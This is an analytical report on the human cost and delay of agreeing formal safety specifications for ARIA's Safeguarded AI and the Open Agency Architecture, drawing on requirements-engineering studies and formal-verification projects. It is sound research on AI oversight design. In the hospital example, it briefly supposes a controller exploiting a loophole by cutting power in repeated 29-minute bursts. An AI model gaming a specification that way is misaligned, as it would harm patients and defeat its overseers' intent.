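# The cost and delay of agreeing stakeholder specifications for formally verified AI deployments

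## What does the plan ask stakeholders to do before a system is deployed?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a design for running powerful AI systems under mathematical guarantees. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed it in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The OAA separates knowledge of the world from the choice of what to do, which a typical large neural network blends together. One part of the system describes the world and records what people want from it, another searches for a plan, and a third acts. The plan is deployed only after software has proved that it respects the recorded wishes and the people affected have voted for it.

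The design grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious science. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. The 2022 post remains the clearest list of the steps, although Dalrymple has since marked it as largely outdated. He still counts the newer programme as an open agency architecture.

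Both versions require a good deal of human work before a system is deployed, which takes money and months. Dalrymple argues for verified AI partly on the grounds that it will be profitable enough for developers to choose it, so a stakeholder process that is too slow or expensive could undermine that argument. Hardly anyone has run such a process on a real system, so estimates of its cost have to draw on related fields such as software engineering and negotiated licensing.

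A deployment is one AI controller or decision-support tool at work in one setting. A stakeholder is a person or body that it affects and whose preferences the process should count. The world-model is the formal mathematical description of the setting, and a specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders want, including what they have not yet put into words. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and software can do most of it. Validation checks that the specification matches what the stakeholders meant, which only they can confirm.

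### The steps, on an electricity grid

In 2022 Dalrymple wanted one AI policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which a badly built AI could cause a global catastrophe. Grid balancing, one of the examples in his 2024 thesis, is a smaller case and easier to follow. A regional grid operator might want an AI controller to decide which power stations run, when batteries charge and which customers lose supply first in a shortage. The stakeholders would include the operator, the generators, factories, hospitals, households and the regulator.

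Representatives of these groups first agree, with the help of an agenda-setting system, on what is negotiable. They might decide to trade off prices, emissions and the order of disconnection, but not the supply to hospitals. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes this system as a recommender that also picks the next physical phenomenon to model and the next wish to formalise. On their account, new items keep joining the agenda, so the representatives would have to return to it.

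AI services that Dalrymple calls modellers then write the world-model. For the grid, it would cover line capacities, weather, demand and the ways equipment fails. He hoped to reduce humans' share of the work to "something more like code review and natural-language feedback". Some modellers would generate sequences of events that the model permits but an engineer would find astonishing, so that the engineer can see where the model is wrong. Kolly and Segerie expect people to check the model line by line. The 2024 thesis also requires teams of humans to audit it, because every later proof holds only relative to the model. If the model leaves out the way ice brings down power lines, a valid proof of safety doesn't show that the grid is safe in icy weather.

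Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes to code, would log each edit to the model and each stakeholder's review of it. It would also record where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Recording deference probably saves more work than it seems to, because a tenants' association doesn't need to audit the transformer equations if it trusts the regulator's engineers to do so.

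The next step is elicitation itself, again with AI help. A hospital manager might start from the demand that wards never lose power. An AI service called an elicitor would turn that into a clause in the language of the world-model, perhaps about interruptions that outlast the back-up generators. To validate the clauses, other elicitors would search for scenarios that satisfy every clause written so far but that people would still hate. For example, the controller might keep the wards lit by cutting off power to the same poor district every evening. For each scenario that people do object to, somebody would have to rewrite a clause. Kolly and Segerie expect most clauses to be prohibitions, such as a rule against raising anyone's probability of dying, because the design is meant to avoid catastrophe and leaves the full range of human values for later.

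In the comments under his post, Dalrymple himself raised the objection that people struggle to evaluate even a few hundred lines of formal statements, so their informal judgement of a plan could be used instead. He replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that a formal property need only limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones. He also hoped that the right formal description would turn out to be short. As evidence that people can review at scale, he cited Google's code base, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three humans by his account. AI assistants could help too, though he warned that reading their output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. Three reviewers per line is a reasonable standard for a company with thousands of engineers, but a hospital or a residents' group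 would struggle to meet it.

A second version-control system holds stakeholders' preferences, and davidad notes that they will need "rebasing" whenever the underlying world-model changes. Rebasing is a programmer's term for redoing one's edits on top of someone else's newer version. For example, if the modellers add rooftop solar panels and home batteries, software can flag a clause about "households without supply", but a person has to decide whether a house running on its own battery counts.

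The next steps don't require the stakeholders. Software trains candidate policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error inside the world-model), using different weightings of the stakeholders' wishes, while a verified simulator searches for ways each candidate could go wrong. A bargaining solver then calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a compromise that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another.

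Kolly and Segerie list open questions that the solver cannot settle: who the stakeholders are, who represents them, how much weight each carries, and how to measure their gains and losses in each scenario. They had countries, religions and future generations in mind. The same questions arise on a smaller scale for the grid, such as whether a factory with 2,000 workers counts as one customer, and the 2022 pipeline has no component that answers them. Somebody has to negotiate the weights before the solver can run, and the plan's cost should include that negotiation.

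Once the solver has a result, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it. They then decide whether the policy is ready, either by a weighted majority vote or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers. Kolly and Segerie add conventional safety testing at this stage, including attempts to interpret the neural network, because Dalrymple expected at least one stakeholder to insist on it. If the stakeholders decide the policy isn't ready, everyone presumably returns to an earlier step.

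The approved policy works at a high level and hands detailed tasks to narrower policies with short time limits. On the grid, one policy might set the day's plan while others respond to a failed generator within seconds. Under the 2024 thesis, people also use monitoring software to watch for incoming data that no longer fits the world-model. A mismatch means the proof may no longer apply, and stakeholders could have to return to work they thought they had finished.

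### What a specification looks like

Dalrymple defines specifications as statements about counterfactual probabilities, meaning the chance of an outcome compared with what would have happened otherwise. His main example puts an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. In rough notation:

P(harm with the controller, and no harm had it done nothing) ≤ *p*

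The limit must hold across all the uncertainty in the world-model, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability. A proof can also be conditional, showing that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of result B at a later time lies within a stated range. For the grid, A might be that the frequency is normal at noon, and B that a hospital has lost power by one o'clock.

Stakeholders have to specify every term in the formula, including *p*, and "one in a million" could describe two very different limits. If the limit applies to each person per year, it permits ten expected cases of harm a year in a region of ten million people. If it applies to the chance that anyone in the region comes to harm, it is far stricter.

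"Doing nothing" is even harder to define. It could mean that human dispatchers carry on as they do today, or that nobody balances the grid. If nobody balanced it, much of the region would lose power and many people would be harmed with or without the AI, so the limit would rule out very little. The formula is also deliberately one-sided, since it counts a blackout that the controller causes but gives no credit for ten that it prevents. Some stakeholders would want that, while others would ask for a second clause about total harm, which the two groups would then have to bargain over.

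In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, ARIA suggested using a societal risk curve, which is more detailed than a single number. The curve plots how often accidents of a given severity, measured in deaths, are allowed to happen. Engineers use such curves in nuclear power and aviation, and ARIA wanted ways to draw them up from public input for high-stakes AI. A curve lets people tolerate small accidents more readily than large ones, but they have to make a judgement at each level of severity instead of just one.

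A reliable method for building AI that obeys any given specification also works for specifications that left out some of the people affected. Dalrymple called this a substantial risk and gave it as the reason for including the social side of the work in the programme.

### How often the work comes round

The cost and delay of the process depend heavily on how many times people must go through it, and the programme's documents are inconsistent on that point.

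The 2022 post describes one top-level policy and one negotiation. A "founding coalition" sets the policy's time limit at "some number of decades", so a generation might pass before anyone had to bargain again. Kolly and Segerie describe much shorter limits, for example a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. They present the time limit as a chance to restart if the results disappoint, and the deletion of a policy as a remedy for malfunctions. The weekly limit is therefore better understood as an opportunity to stop than as a timetable for renegotiation, which would require stakeholders to meet 52 times a year.

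Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests much more work for stakeholders. It calls for processes through which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, suggest bargaining solutions, and make go/no-go decisions about "any new deployment, release, or publication". This wording does not quite require a separate elicitation, bargain and vote for each new controller, though that is the most demanding reading. "Any new" applies to the go/no-go decision, which could be a vote on whether a new controller meets an existing specification. The words "release" and "publication" also fit the laboratory that develops the AI at least as well as the grid operator that installs it. ARIA's call for proposals later in 2024 supports the narrower reading, since it treats decisions about deployments, releases and publications as part of research organisations' governance, separately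 from its questions about public deliberation.

ARIA asked for tools to help people decide on specifications and acceptable risks "for a given application domain". The risk curves would likewise guide decisions about deploying applications within a domain. For example, electricity would have a risk curve, and each new grid controller would have to stay under it.

That leaves three readings of the plan: elicit specifications from stakeholders once, once per domain, or once per deployment. Suppose that 40 controllers enter service across four domains. The first reading requires one full round of elicitation and bargaining, the second requires four, and the third requires 40. But the rounds would differ enormously in size. A single settlement meant to hold for the whole world for decades could easily cost more than 40 regional grid agreements, so the number of rounds alone does not determine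 which reading is cheapest.

The texts best fit a mixed process, in which stakeholders agree on a specification for each domain and then approve or reject each deployment under it. The work would continue after the first agreement. Dalrymple lists updating network models, for instance to include new rooftop solar installations, as a possible energy application, and he wants the programme's interface to support "developing new safety specifications in light of shortfalls". Every such update can reopen some of the specification's clauses.

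### Where the plan stands

ARIA published the first version of the thesis in February 2024 and revised it twice that year. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) records that these revisions moved the work on stakeholders from the machine-learning part of the programme to the part that builds its foundations. ARIA then offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of research on this work, with another £1 million to follow for studies of social impact. It chose six teams, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy, to develop deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematical constructions. The £3.4 million is just under 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million. It funds inventing the process, so it doesn't show what running the process once would cost.

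The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed and put its effort into a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. The funding was £18 million, according to Ammann in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026).

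By then, Dalrymple was less confident in the timetable. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported from a Guardian interview that he doubted the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would arrive in time "given the economic pressure". He favoured controlling and mitigating the damage as the next best thing. His remark was about the whole field, but it counts against any safety process that adds months to a deployment.

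Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. The change left existing contracts for tools and theory as they were, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announcement. In her thesis, Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and she turns the programme towards making society more resilient. She still lists preference elicitation and bargaining as open problems, and asks for methods that work with incomplete information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. Two years after the first thesis, the programme has teams working on how stakeholders should agree on a specification but does not yet claim an answer.

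The plan's applications start with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May 2026, opened a fund worth £20 million according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page. The teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week sprints according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026.

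Cybersecurity is a sensible area for testing proofs, but a poor test of whether stakeholders can agree on a specification. Dalrymple's favoured example in the 2025 interview was a verified firewall for the connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. The operators at both ends want the same thing from it, and the only party with opposed interests is the attacker, who has no say in the specification. A grid controller that decides which customers lose power would be a better test of agreement, because those customers' interests conflict. Energy remains on Ammann's list of later applications, but the programme ends in December 2027, and she has yet to decide whether to hold another call for applications that year.

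## How much time and effort do engineering projects spend finding out what people want?

Engineers call this work requirements engineering. A requirement is a statement of something a system must do or a limit it must stay within. Analysts gather requirements, settle conflicts between them, check the written version with the people concerned and update it as requirements change. This work overlaps substantially with elicitation and validation in the Open Agency Architecture, and researchers have published figures on its cost for decades.

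Most of the figures come from business software, where the customer employs or contracts the developers. Households on a regional grid have no such relationship with the developers, so the figures apply to a grid controller only by analogy and probably understate the work of finding out what those households want.

### Effort and calendar time

*A field study of the requirements engineering practice in Australian software industry* (Sadraei, Aurum and colleagues, 2007) collects five earlier estimates of how much of a project goes on requirements. Two are rules of thumb, one from the software engineer Barry Boehm and one from Alexander and Stevens. The other three come from samples of real projects, by Chatzoglou and Macaulay, by MacDonell and Shepperd, and by Hofmann and Lehner in *Requirements engineering as a success factor in software projects* (2001).

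| Estimate | Basis | Share of effort or cost | Share of calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boehm | experience | 6% | – |
| Alexander and Stevens | experience | 5%, without the system specification | about 25%, plus 20–25% for the system specification |
| Hofmann and Lehner | 15 teams in telecommunications and banking | 15.7% on average | – |
| Chatzoglou and Macaulay | survey of 107 projects | – | over 15% |
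| MacDonell and Shepperd | 16 projects at one company | median 0%, highest 11% | – |

MacDonell and Shepperd's company mostly counted requirements work as planning or design, so the median of zero doesn't mean that nobody there talked to the customers. The 15.7 per cent in Hofmann and Lehner's sample is more informative because it is broken down into 6.4 per cent of the project's effort for elicitation, 6.2 for modelling and 3.1 for checking the results.

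Even with agreed categories, the effort figures are uncertain. In their own study, Sadraei and colleagues interviewed people from 28 projects at 16 Australian companies, and members of the same team gave quite different accounts of where the effort had gone. Some of the work left no record. In projects for internal customers, only 57 per cent of the negotiation was explicit, meaning visible to the whole team and somebody's stated responsibility. The rest was informal or didn't happen.

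For ordinary business software, 5 to 16 per cent of effort is a reasonable range, and the best measured figure is 16 per cent. On a £1 million project, that range is £50,000 to £160,000. The range is old, and Sadraei and colleagues left out agile methods, in which a team revisits the requirements every few weeks instead of settling them at the start. It also appears to count only the project team's hours, not the time customers spend in workshops. If the customer were a tenants' association with one part-time employee, somebody would have to pay for that time.

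The calendar time spent on requirements is harder to reduce than the effort. Alexander and Stevens's rule of thumb is that requirements take 5 per cent of a project's effort but about 25 per cent of its time. If both numbers are right, the project runs at a fifth of its average staffing during that period (5 ÷ 25), with a few analysts at work and most of the programmers yet to start. Staffing then rises to about 1.3 times the average (95 ÷ 75). Alexander and Stevens also suggest that the requirements stage should last no more than about three months, depending on the size of the project.

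Much of that time is probably waiting. Suppose an analyst interviews 12 people about the grid controller for two hours each. The interviews take 24 hours, and writing them up takes another week. But the hospital manager has no free afternoon for three weeks, the regulator's staff need their lawyers' permission to talk, and the factory's answers contradict the grid operator's, so the analyst has to go back to both. A board that meets once a month then has to approve the document. Two weeks of work can easily take three months this way, and hiring a second analyst wouldn't shorten the wait for the board.

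In the Australian study, negotiation and validation together took about 30 per cent of requirements effort, whether the customer was internal or external. Elicitation's share was about a third as large for external customers as for internal ones. One possible reason is that external customers arrive with a specific written request, although only five projects in the sample had external customers. Households on a grid are also external, but they arrive without a written request, so the low share is no reason to expect little elicitation work in an OAA deployment.

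### How analysts find out

Analysts usually start with interviews. In a structured interview, the analyst works through prepared questions, while in an open one, the analyst follows wherever the answers lead. Workshops bring stakeholders together, so that the hospital manager and the factory owner can discuss their disagreements directly instead of through the analyst. In observation, the analyst sits in the control room during a shift and notes what the dispatchers do. Analysts can also build a rough prototype and watch people react to it, or ask an expert to think aloud while solving a problem. In card sorting, people group cards labelled with, for example, types of customer, which shows the distinctions that matter to them.

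*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006), a systematic review of empirical studies by Davis, Dieste and colleagues, compared ways of finding out what people want. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience made no clear difference, and the studies found no significant benefit from showing people intermediate representations, such as draft models.

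A structured interview needs little equipment and, on this evidence, no experienced interviewer, which helps limit the cost of elicitation. But the cost rises with every person interviewed. Effectiveness here mostly means how much an analyst learns from a person, so a technique could do well on that measure without resolving conflicts between what stakeholders want.

Interviews also have trouble capturing tacit knowledge, which people use but can't or won't explain. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a report by the ARIA-funded startup HASH, describes this problem in the supply of medicines. Planners keep much of their reasoning in their heads, including how they weigh trade-offs and when they bend the rules. A planner can probably explain the trade-offs with some prompting, but may not want to tell a stranger about bending the rules. A formal specification would need both, because a controller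 that follows only the written rules will behave differently from the people it replaces.

### What goes wrong, and how fast requirements change

NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") is a series of international surveys in which practitioners report what goes wrong. In 2017, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues published results from 228 companies in ten countries. The most common complaint was incomplete or hidden requirements, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer. The causes respondents gave included lack of time and inexperienced staff.

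These are opinions, and developers have an obvious motive to blame the customer for leaving things out. The complaint about inexperience seems to conflict with the finding by Davis and colleagues that an analyst's experience made little difference, but both can be true. The review covered how well analysts use a technique, and an inexperienced team can fail in other ways, for instance by never speaking to the night shift. If hidden requirements are the main problem, a longer questionnaire won't help much, because somebody has to find the stakeholders and situations that nobody thought to ask about. Dalrymple gives this job to AI elicitors that search for bad scenarios.

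Requirements also change after everyone has agreed to them. Using data from his clients' projects, the software analyst Capers Jones estimated that requirements grow by an average of about 2 per cent a month between the end of the requirements stage and the end of coding. That would add 27 per cent in a year and 43 per cent in 18 months, if it compounds. Growth doesn't capture every change, because a team can delete one requirement and add another without changing the total.

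A safety specification might change less often than the features of a payroll system, since people's views on hospital blackouts are presumably more stable than their views on screen layouts. But regulation tends to bring more changes. In the Australian study, pharmaceutical companies spent a larger share of their requirements effort on managing changes than other industries did, and Sadraei and colleagues think external rules are the most likely reason. The first OAA deployments would mostly be in regulated industries, and each change there would cost more than in business software, because a revised clause can invalidate a proof and require another vote.

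### Does early work pay for itself?

Many textbooks argue that careful elicitation saves more money than it costs, in which case a stakeholder process could add nothing to a project's cost or even reduce it. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Boehm reported that an error in the requirements of a large system could cost around 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. In small systems the ratio was closer to five. Late fixes cost more because people have by then written code, tests and manuals that depend on the error, whereas at the start a wrong sentence in a document takes a minute to correct.

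Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested this in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), using records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. They found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to resolve an issue the longer it had gone unfixed. Their sample is much larger and more recent than the ones behind Boehm's curve, and the result is strong evidence against treating the curve as a law. However, the teams all used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and working carefully throughout may have kept their late fixes easy. The study also measured only developers' effort, not the harm a fault might do to a patient or a grid customer before it was fixed.

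The older pattern could return for verified AI, though nobody has measured this. If stakeholders discover after the vote that a clause protects the wrong people, they have to repeat most of the process. The computing might be quick by then, but the vote would take as long as it did the first time.

Advocates of early work also cite a chart of NASA projects attributed to Werner Gruhl, an analyst at the agency. Projects that spent only a few per cent of their budget on defining the mission before development tended to overrun much further than those that spent around 10 per cent. But definition at NASA includes preliminary design studies as well as requirements, and haste could explain the pattern, since a rushed project may both spend too little on definition and start with an unrealistic budget. An overrun can also make spending on definition look low if it is measured as a share of final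 cost. If two projects each spend $10 million on definition, and one finishes at $100 million and the other at $200 million, the shares are 10 and 5 per cent.

Suppose a project raises its spending on requirements from 6 to 16 per cent of the budget. In MacDonell and Shepperd's sample, 40 to 50 per cent of effort went on rework, meaning finding and correcting defects that turn up in testing. If rework takes a similar share of this project's budget, the extra spending pays for itself once it removes roughly a fifth to a quarter of that rework.

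That seems achievable, but the evidence for it is weak. *Field study on requirements engineering* started from the assumption that more effort on requirements makes change requests and project failures less likely, but found no statistically significant effect. The three patterns it identified in how teams did the work also didn't differ significantly in effort or efficiency. A null result can also mean that a study was too small to detect a real saving. Jarzębowicz and Poniatowska (2020) explain in *Exploring Impact of Requirements Engineering on Other IT Project Areas* that better studies are rare because tracing the effects of requirements work through a whole project takes a great deal of effort, so researchers and companies can't easily base their decisions on evidence.

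Statistics on project failure don't measure how much time and effort projects spend finding out what people want. The Standish Group (1995), a research firm, reported that only 16.2 per cent of software projects finished on time and on budget, and 9 per cent in larger companies. It estimated that American companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion on cancelled software projects that year. People often quote these numbers to show what neglected requirements cost.

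*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied the Standish definitions to forecasts from more than 1,200 real projects and concluded that Standish's figures were meaningless. Standish judges a project against its first estimate and penalises only overruns, so its figures depend as much on how people estimate as on how well they build software. An organisation that pads its estimates looks successful, while one whose estimates are accurate on average, and so too low about half the time, looks like a failure.

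Hofmann and Lehner call deficient requirements the biggest cause of project failure and cite Jones's finding that requirements work is deficient in more than 75 per cent of enterprises. A fault that common can't by itself explain why some projects fail and others succeed, because many successful projects must have it too. It is safer to treat elicitation for an OAA deployment as a cost, and to include savings from reduced rework only when somebody has measured them.

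### ARIA's application teams

The nearest direct evidence comes from Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA. In August 2024, the programme invited teams to explore applications in safety-critical industries, such as energy, transport and medicine. It set aside £5.4 million for about ten teams, an average of about £540,000 each, to run pilots of 12 to 15 months. Some teams could work part-time.

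The teams had to learn what their customers needed, elicit requirements and draft models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones. They also had to produce a map of stakeholders and a plausible path to deployment. Elicitation accounted for only part of the £540,000, which also had to cover datasets or simulators, a series of test problems and ways of evaluating controllers. The call also offered funding to end users who would supply information and feedback without building anything. ARIA thus recognised customers' time as a cost, which the older software studies mostly leave out.

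ARIA's call defined the people to consult quite narrowly, as customers and end users, meaning the operators of a system such as a rail network or a drug factory. The pilots could therefore test whether analysts can turn an operator's needs into a specification, but they weren't designed to settle conflicts between an operator and the public. The selection criteria also favoured easier cases, because ARIA wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle and that somebody already managed, at least approximately, in practice.

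SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) has published the fullest account. HASH leads the project with computer scientists at the University of Oxford (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). Over 2025, the team held more than 100 in-depth interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. Pickering's *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the team had reached at least 35 people by the end of April. If the work began in December 2024, as the call planned, the team reached roughly six new people a month.

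The interviews can't have filled that time. If each took a day and a half, including arranging it and writing it up, 100 interviews would take 150 working days, or about two-thirds of one person's year. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes, turned them into mathematical models with Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers, and generated synthetic data where companies wouldn't share their own. The project therefore fits the older pattern, in which elicitation takes modest effort but a lot of calendar time.

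Companies gave several reasons for slow progress that had little to do with what they wanted. HASH lists data locked in individual machines, suppliers who can't or won't share information, and large software migrations that leave no room for experiments. Sending sensitive data to an outside AI provider also often triggers a long security review. HASH tried to lower these barriers by choosing pilots with clearer decision rules and by offering its platform free to pilot partners. A startup that hopes to sell the platform later can afford this, but it means pilot partners will pay less than an ordinary customer would.

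After a year of this work, the safety criteria in the public report are still in plain language. For shipments that must stay cold, the system must "always correctly detect and respond to temperature excursions", which are breaches of the allowed range. It must never recommend an action that raises the risk of a breach, or take stock from a higher-priority destination to supply a lower one. HASH wrote the report for supply-chain managers as well as AI researchers, so more formal versions may exist elsewhere, but the published criteria leave the most difficult choices open. No real sensor detects every breach, so somebody would have to choose a probability to replace "always". The rule about destinations works only once people agree which hospital or country comes first.

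The same difficulty appears in HASH's plan for handling shortages, which should avoid "disproportionate harm to specific geographies or patient groups". People could agree on that wording and still disagree about what counts as "disproportionate". The interviewees were supply-chain professionals from drug manufacturers, logistics firms and technology startups, and the report mentions no interviews with patients. It may also miss disagreements within companies, since there were only about two interviewees from each.

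The interviews suggest that some of the cost isn't new. Companies already settle trade-offs between speed, safety and expense through regular meetings, reviews and escalation to senior staff. HASH criticises this process as slow and informal, but the companies pay for it with or without AI. A specification adds the cost of further work, such as writing down the reasoning behind those decisions and consulting people who have never been in the meetings. HASH's path to deployment has six stages, and only the last, automated action, requires formalised safety requirements and risk tolerances. Earlier stages, such as combining data and documenting decisions, are meant to be useful in themselves, so a company could spread the cost over several years.

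Other teams have published less about this side of their work. The University of York received £460,000 to study, in simulated environments, how to deploy frontier AI models safely in automated driving. That is close to the average award, but it doesn't show how much was spent on requirements. A University of Oxford group is working on the closest match to the grid example, the coordination of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* includes "application-side requirements" in one of its three objectives. Its listed key outputs are technical: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to stabilise the grid's frequency. It gives no figures for interviews, time or cost.

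A second phase would have produced better evidence. ARIA planned to fund two to four full-time teams with a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (the call gives both figures) to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. These teams would have used the programme's AI tools to write models and specifications, so their work could have been compared with the manual work of the first phase. ARIA wanted an operator to be using such a system by 2028.

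Dalrymple's programme dropped that call when it moved its applications to cybersecurity. The first-phase projects could finish as scheduled, and ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. HASH planned to begin pilots with multinational firms in 2026, which would test its safety constraints in industrial settings.

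## What does it add to make the requirements formal and have stakeholders check them?

HASH's published criteria for medicine shipments are in ordinary English, and software can't prove that a controller meets criteria written that way. Somebody has to rewrite each criterion as a formula, and the people the criterion protects then have to confirm that the formula matches what they meant. Most conventional projects write only the English document, so nearly all of this work is an incremental cost, beyond what the project would have spent anyway.

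### One sentence about a hospital

Suppose the hospital manager in the grid example asks that "the hospital must not lose power for long". Dalrymple wants definitions of terms such as "injured" to be in the same language as the world-model, so "lose power" must be defined using things the model contains. The definition could use the voltage at the hospital's meter, but the controller would then avoid some outages that harm nobody, because working generators can keep the wards lit when there is no voltage at the meter. A definition based on power in the wards is closer to what the manager wants, but it requires the modellers to describe the generators, their fuel and how often they fail to start.

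The next job is to define "for long". Temporal logic is a notation for statements about when things happen. Signal temporal logic (STL), a version for measured quantities such as voltage, has an operator F for "at some moment in this window" and an operator G for "at every moment in this window". If "long" means 30 minutes, a long outage is:

long outage = F[0, 1 year] G[0, 30 minutes] (the wards have no power)

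The requirement is that there is no moment in the year when the power is off and stays off for the next 30 minutes.

The formula has a loophole. A controller could cut the power for 29 minutes, restore it for one minute and repeat. The wards would be without power for more than 23 hours a day, but no single outage would be long. No human dispatcher would consider this obeying the rule, but software that searches for the cheapest permitted policy might find it. Closing the loophole takes a second clause, perhaps a limit on the total minutes lost in a day, and the stakeholders have to agree on that number too.

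No operator can promise that a storm will never black out a hospital, so the requirement also needs a probability. In the form Dalrymple suggests, which compares the AI with what would have happened otherwise, it might become:

P(long outage with the controller, and none with today's dispatchers) ≤ 0.001 for each hospital in each year

The comparison seems fair, since nobody should blame the controller for an outage that the dispatchers couldn't have prevented either. But it makes the world-model larger, because the modellers have to describe how the dispatchers would have handled the same storm. It also opens another loophole, because the formula compares whole years. If the dispatchers would have had one long outage in a year, the controller could cause ten more that year and none would count. To close the loophole, the clause would have to compare outages one by one.

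| Words in the request | What they leave open | Who would have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the hospital" | one hospital, all hospitals, or also care homes and patients on ventilators at home | the regulator and health authorities, with a hearing for anyone left out |
| "lose power" | at the meter or on the wards | hospital engineers |
| "for long" | 30 minutes or four hours, in one outage or added up | doctors and hospital managers |
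| "must not" | the probability, and whether it applies to each hospital or to the region | the regulator and the customers who bear the cost |
| (unstated) | compared with today's dispatchers, another controller or no control at all | all the parties, by negotiation |

Engineers can settle what counts as power, but the other choices affect who keeps power and who loses it. If the controller may hardly ever disconnect hospitals, it has to disconnect someone else more often. A specialist who writes "30 minutes" because it is a round number is therefore deciding on behalf of patients and their neighbours. They may not notice, because the English sentence hasn't changed.

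One sentence needed about five decisions, not counting repairs. A specification that started from 30 such sentences would therefore need 150 decisions. If each decision took six representatives an hour, the total would be 900 person-hours, or more than half of one person's working year. Nobody has measured this for a grid, and reusable patterns for common requirements could reduce the time. The estimate suggests that making the decisions takes longer than writing the formulas, since a specialist could write the ones above in an afternoon.

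### Writing a specification and proving it

The best-documented figures come from seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). A team in Australia proved that the kernel's code meets its specification. The team spent about four person-months on the abstract specification, a 4,900-line description of the kernel's behaviour. The proof specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, or 33 times as much work, and tools and libraries took about nine more.

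The four months spent on specification are more relevant to the OAA than the proof figures people often quote for formal methods, because in the OAA AI systems are supposed to find the proofs. Four months is also an underestimate, because the team had to keep revising the specification during the proof. The first stage of proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one. About half of the changes fixed errors in the algorithms or design, and the others made the proof easier. The seL4 team could make such changes after talking with the kernel's designers, but in an OAA deployment some of them would have to go back to the stakeholders.

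Proving two security properties after the original work also took a lot of effort (Klein et al., 2014). Integrity, which means that a program can't alter data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn what it has no right to read, took 40.7 person-months over 21 months. Of that, 18.5 person-months went on tightening the specification and repairing the earlier proofs, more than four times the effort of writing the original specification.

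The specification needed tightening because it left some choices open. For example, if a specification allows a value to be either 0 or 1, a program can satisfy it and still leak somebody else's secret by choosing the value according to that secret. Social specifications have the same weakness. A clause that lets the controller disconnect any one of three districts in a shortage also lets it pick the same district every time. If residents object later, the team has to revise the clause and repeat any proof that relied on it.

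Two other projects suggest that specification can take fairly little effort. Tokeneer, an access-control system built for the US National Security Agency, checks a visitor's fingerprint against a smart card before unlocking a secure room. Its developers spent about 260 person-days on the core system, including a formal specification and roughly 10,000 lines of code, so the specification alone can't have taken more than a few months. At Amazon, engineers described system designs in a language called TLA+ and used software to search the designs' possible states for errors. Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that engineers could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. That time includes almost no proof effort, because the engineers checked designs and did not prove the final code correct.

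None of these projects closely resembles a specification of social outcomes. The seL4 specification describes how software behaves, and its writers knew what a kernel should do. Amazon's engineers described their own designs, so the person who wrote a specification could usually say whether it was right. Tokeneer is the closest match, because it had an outside client and governed which people could enter a room, but the client had already decided who should get in. None of the projects had to agree on an acceptable probability of harm with parties who wanted different things. The figures therefore measure how long specialists take to write down an intention that a small group already shares. That took between a few weeks and several months, and a specification for a grid controller would take at least as long.

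### How well people read specifications

Klein et al. warn that security proofs fail when "the property proved does not mean what one thought it did". Validation is supposed to prevent this. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis aims for a tool that lets experts in a field such as power grids write and refine specifications without being mathematicians. Researchers have tested whether such experts can also tell a good specification from a bad one.

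In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formulas in signal temporal logic. Participants saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red robots. A formula described which plans the blue robot was allowed to make. Participants had to say whether every allowed plan would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

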